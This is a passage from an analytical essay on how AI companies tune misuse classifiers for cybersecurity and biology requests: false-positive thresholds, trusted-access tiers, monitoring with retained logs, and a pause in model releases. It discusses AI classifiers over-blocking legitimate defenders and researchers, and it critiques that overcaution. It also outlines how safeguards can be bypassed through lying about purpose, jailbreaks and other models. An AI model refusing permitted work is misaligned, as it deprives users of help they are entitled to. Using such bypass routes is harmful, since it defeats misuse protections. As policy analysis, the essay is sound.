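A more practical objection is that "later" may never come for some users. Each new model may be capable enough to justify a new broad classifier, so the people whose work is closest to the danger may have to wait again. For example, Opus 5 had only narrow biology safeguards, but Opus 5.5 had broad ones. Anthropic did narrow Fable's biology classifier within two months, so it kept its promise for students and patients, but virologists have had to turn to a trusted access program instead.

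Blocking misuse also prevents less harm as time passes. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Once attackers can get the same help elsewhere, a block on Claude does less to stop them, and defenders will have had time to repair some of the flaws that the model can find. A wide margin mostly delays attackers, and the case for it weakens over time unless competitors withhold the same capabilities.

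### Fable with blocks, or no Fable

Mowshowitz argued that without Fable, users would have had only Opus. At launch, Anthropic had no classifier that could have cut fallbacks from about 5% to 1%. Opus 4.8 also remained available under the same conditions, so anyone who disliked Fable's restrictions could ignore the new model.

The argument is convincing as a defense of the launch. For the rule, it means that C has to be measured against what the user could otherwise have had.

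But this argument would justify almost any false positive rate below 100%, so it doesn't help Anthropic decide which rate to accept. It is also weaker once a better classifier is possible. Mowshowitz doesn't dispute this, and wanted Anthropic to reduce the rate to 1% and then to 0.1%, because the vast majority of requests aren't malicious. The argument also doesn't automatically justify rules that Anthropic could have drawn more narrowly from the start, such as the one on language-model development.

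### When blocking defenders helps attackers

Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that during early testing Fable 5 passed routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics to Opus 4.8. Such blocks may do far more harm than annoying a programmer, because an intruder can keep copying data while the people responding to the break-in look for another model.

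Defenders can argue that a strict safeguard may help attackers on balance, because attackers lie about their purposes, look for jailbreaks and use other models, while defenders tend to follow the rules and use the tools their employers have approved. Manoj Nair of Snyk, which sells software security tools, says in OpenAI's announcement of a program for defenders that attackers are already turning frontier models into weapons. Snyk is a partner in that program, but Anthropic's own misuse reports support his point, since they describe criminals using its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models.

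If H is $10,000 and a mistaken block costs $1, the rule gives a threshold of about 1 in 10,000. If the block delays an investigation and costs $1,000, the threshold rises to about 1 in 11. A classifier that uses the same threshold for greetings and incident response doesn't account for this difference.

The argument is strongest for incident response, log analysis and malware, and much weaker for exploit development. The criminals in Anthropic's reports had capable models, but only the distillers had Fable, and the older models are much worse at turning flaws into working attacks. Most defenders also don't need to write exploits to do their jobs. Those who do, for instance to check that a repair works, are better served by verified access than by a looser public model.

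### Wide margins in biology

Wide margins are easier to justify in biology than in cybersecurity because the damage is harder to contain. A software company can send a fix to all its customers within hours, but nobody can do that for a new pathogen, which also spreads to people who have nothing to do with the attack. Dangerous research can also look like ordinary science until late in the process, so a classifier that responds only to clear signs of a weapon may react too late.

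Someone who accepts all this can still object to how wide the margin was in June. Answering a question about natural selection in giraffes doesn't help an attacker, so blocking it prevents no harm even if the person asking is malicious. The block makes sense only if the classifier can't tell such questions from disguised research, and that limitation is a reason to improve the classifier quickly.

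For virology and toxicology, the objection has to be about C. Anthropic believes AI can do the most good in biology and medicine. If a frontier model could bring a treatment forward by a year, then blocking the researchers also leads to deaths, even though nobody can name the patients. A dollar's worth of lost time is a poor estimate of that harm. But blocked researchers can still use Opus 5, so they lose only what Fable would have added.

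A defensible threshold for blocking requests is hard to set because the harms from false alarms and from missed misuse are both large and uncertain. This makes vetting users attractive, since it is easier to find out whether someone works at a vaccine laboratory than to agree on how much expected pandemic harm to assign to each request.

### OpenAI's three levels of access

OpenAI relies heavily on knowing who is asking. Its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026) described three levels of access.

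| Level | Safeguards | Intended work |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Standard | General use and programming |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber | Fewer blocks by classifiers for verified defenders | Code review, malware analysis, detection engineering, checking repairs |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | The most permissive, with stronger verification and account controls | Authorized penetration testing and attacks on test systems |

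The company illustrates the levels with a request to write an exploit for a known flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites. On the standard model, a classifier may flag the conversation, and the user sees a message suggesting that they rephrase the request or apply for verified access. Or the model may decline to write the exploit but offer safer help, such as a program that checks whether a system runs a vulnerable version. With Trusted Access, GPT-5.5 writes the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on.

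OpenAI then asks the models to run a command on a live target through the exploit. GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access declines and offers to check systems that the user owns. GPT-5.5-Cyber writes the attack and tests it on a local copy. Nothing in the request shows who owns the target, so OpenAI has to rely on the account's verification. If OpenAI approves the wrong person, little in the conversation would reveal the mistake.

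Anthropic's classifiers hand the whole request to an older model, while OpenAI's standard model can stay in the conversation and give a safer answer that does the defensive part of the task. For a company that only wants to know whether it is exposed, this may be more useful than an answer from a weaker model. But OpenAI's model has to guess what the user needs, and if the classifier stops the user first, they get only the message.

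Trusted Access also covers reverse engineering of compiled programs, which helps defenders who don't have the source code. It doesn't cover stealing credentials, hiding on a network or attacking other people's systems. OpenAI says the program suits the vast majority of legitimate defensive work but gives no false positive rates, so it's unclear whether OpenAI wrongly blocks verified defenders less often than Anthropic does.

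GPT-5.5-Cyber was mainly more permissive than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI didn't intend it to be much more capable. The stakes were higher with the company's later models. On September 1, the day Fable 5.1 came out, Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* that OpenAI planned to release its Astra model broadly but let only a limited group of testers use its full power. Fable and Mythos are divided in much the same way.

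In November, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced a more capable model for security research, trained to stay within the limits researchers set. This training helps when an honest tester gives the model a target and doesn't want it to attack neighboring systems. It protects less against a user who lies about which targets are authorized.

### Google's separate cyber models

Google keeps some of its cyber capabilities in special models for selected customers. In July, Google DeepMind (2026) announced Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber for governments and trusted partners only, because the technology is dual-use. These users reach the model through CodeMender, Google's system for finding and repairing software flaws. The company wanted defenders to get to these flaws before attackers could exploit them.

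It then built a larger scheme around a newer model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber. Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* describes offering the model and CodeMender to a trusted group of cloud customers, government agencies and security companies. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* gives healthcare and telecommunications providers as examples of the defenders the company wants to reach first.

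A user who works through a product like CodeMender has less room to steer the model toward an attack, much as with Anthropic's Claude Security. Google can also decide whom to trust before anyone sends a request, so it relies less on classifiers to guess. But organizations that Google hasn't selected get no help from the special model. A false positive rate doesn't count this exclusion, because someone without access can't have a request blocked, so a company could report very few false positives by restricting who gets access.

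Google has also begun to offer customers CodeMender's basic capabilities with its generally available Gemini models, so those capabilities aren't limited to selected defenders.

### Checking afterwards instead of blocking

A company can also answer a doubtful request and watch what the user does next. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes three possible treatments for cyber requests to Fable 5: allow, monitor or block.

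Monitoring lowers H, because the company may stop an attacker before they do damage. Suppose that C is $1, H is $10,000, and monitoring prevents 80% of the harm from requests that get through. H then falls to $2,000, so the threshold for blocking rises from about 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 2,000. Fable could answer requests whose probability of misuse falls between these two values.

A series of requests also provides much better evidence than one. Suppose 1 account in 100,000 belongs to an attacker, and the classifier flags 99% of attackers' requests and 0.5% of everyone else's. After one flagged request, the chance that the account belongs to an attacker is about 0.2%. If the flags are independent, the chance rises to 28% after two in a row and almost 99% after three.

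False alarms from the same user often aren't independent. A calculation that assumes they are would have made the disease modeler whose sessions kept switching to Opus 4.8 look like a determined attacker, because the same harmless material probably triggered the classifier each time. Before the company bans anyone, it needs a person or a more capable AI system to read the conversations, so it has to keep them.

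This is one reason Anthropic's data rules matter for false positives. At launch, Fable 5 users had to let the company keep their data for 30 days. Mowshowitz agreed with Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, that such a rule makes malicious use easier to detect and that releasing very capable models safely would require new measures like it. But retention moves the burden from the few people whose work is blocked to all users, including hospitals and banks that may not be allowed to leave sensitive records with a supplier.

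Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which Anthropic announced with Fable 5.1, are meant to ease this conflict. The records stay in cloud storage that the customer fully controls. According to TechSpot, customers get more control over data and logs while Anthropic's safety controls remain active. If the checks work well on records stored this way, a bank could have its traffic monitored without giving Anthropic a lasting copy.

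The arrangement probably works better against a rogue employee or a stolen account than against a malicious customer, since that customer controls the evidence. It was not ready in September. Anthropic planned to phase it in starting later in the fall, and until then it let eligible customers use Fable 5.1 with no data retention. Without stored conversations, Anthropic can't go back and look for patterns, so the classifiers that act during the conversation have to catch more.

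Monitoring is a poor substitute for blocking when one answer can do irreversible harm. A ransomware campaign takes many steps, and Anthropic can interrupt it at any of them. If Fable gives somebody the missing piece of a biological weapon design, closing the account the next day achieves little. Anthropic can therefore replace more of its blocks with monitoring in cybersecurity than in biology.

### The pause of November 30

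Anthropic has since paused the public release of new frontier models, delaying some launches, until its misuse classifiers improve. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei's essay, which says the company found the classifiers "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".

The pause on releases, which has no fixed length and depends on the classifiers, is a separate decision from the six-week delay in the headlines. That delay concerns pretraining, the first stage of building the next model. Lotz reports that Anthropic wanted the time mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that no security incident prompted it.

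In June, Anthropic also had classifiers that weren't ready, but it widened the safety margin and released the model. In November it held the models back. Two explanations fit the rule. H may have risen so much with the newer models that even a wide margin would let too much harm through. Or a wide enough margin may have been possible, but would have blocked too much legitimate work for the release to be worthwhile. Amodei's wording, which is about misuse and more capable models, fits the first explanation better but doesn't exclude the second.

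The pause applies to new models, so it doesn't show that Anthropic struck the wrong balance in September. A classifier that is good enough for Fable 5.1 may not be good enough for a model that can do more damage with each missed request. Three weeks before the essay appeared, Anthropic released Fable 5.2, which blocked fewer requests in early tests.

The pause shows that the September balance was temporary. Better classifiers let Anthropic reduce false positives, but a more capable model can cancel that gain because the same miss rate then does more harm. The pause also limits the argument for starting with broad safeguards and narrowing them later, since Anthropic now thinks some models shouldn't start at all until the classifiers are better.

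Mowshowitz's point looks stronger as a result. In June, a reader could doubt that Anthropic would have withheld a valuable model because it lacked a precise classifier. It has now done so, days after its stock market debut. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company has also moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and is moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. If these staff build classifiers that separate attackers from defenders more reliably, their work could both end the pause and reduce the number of harmless requests that Fable blocks.
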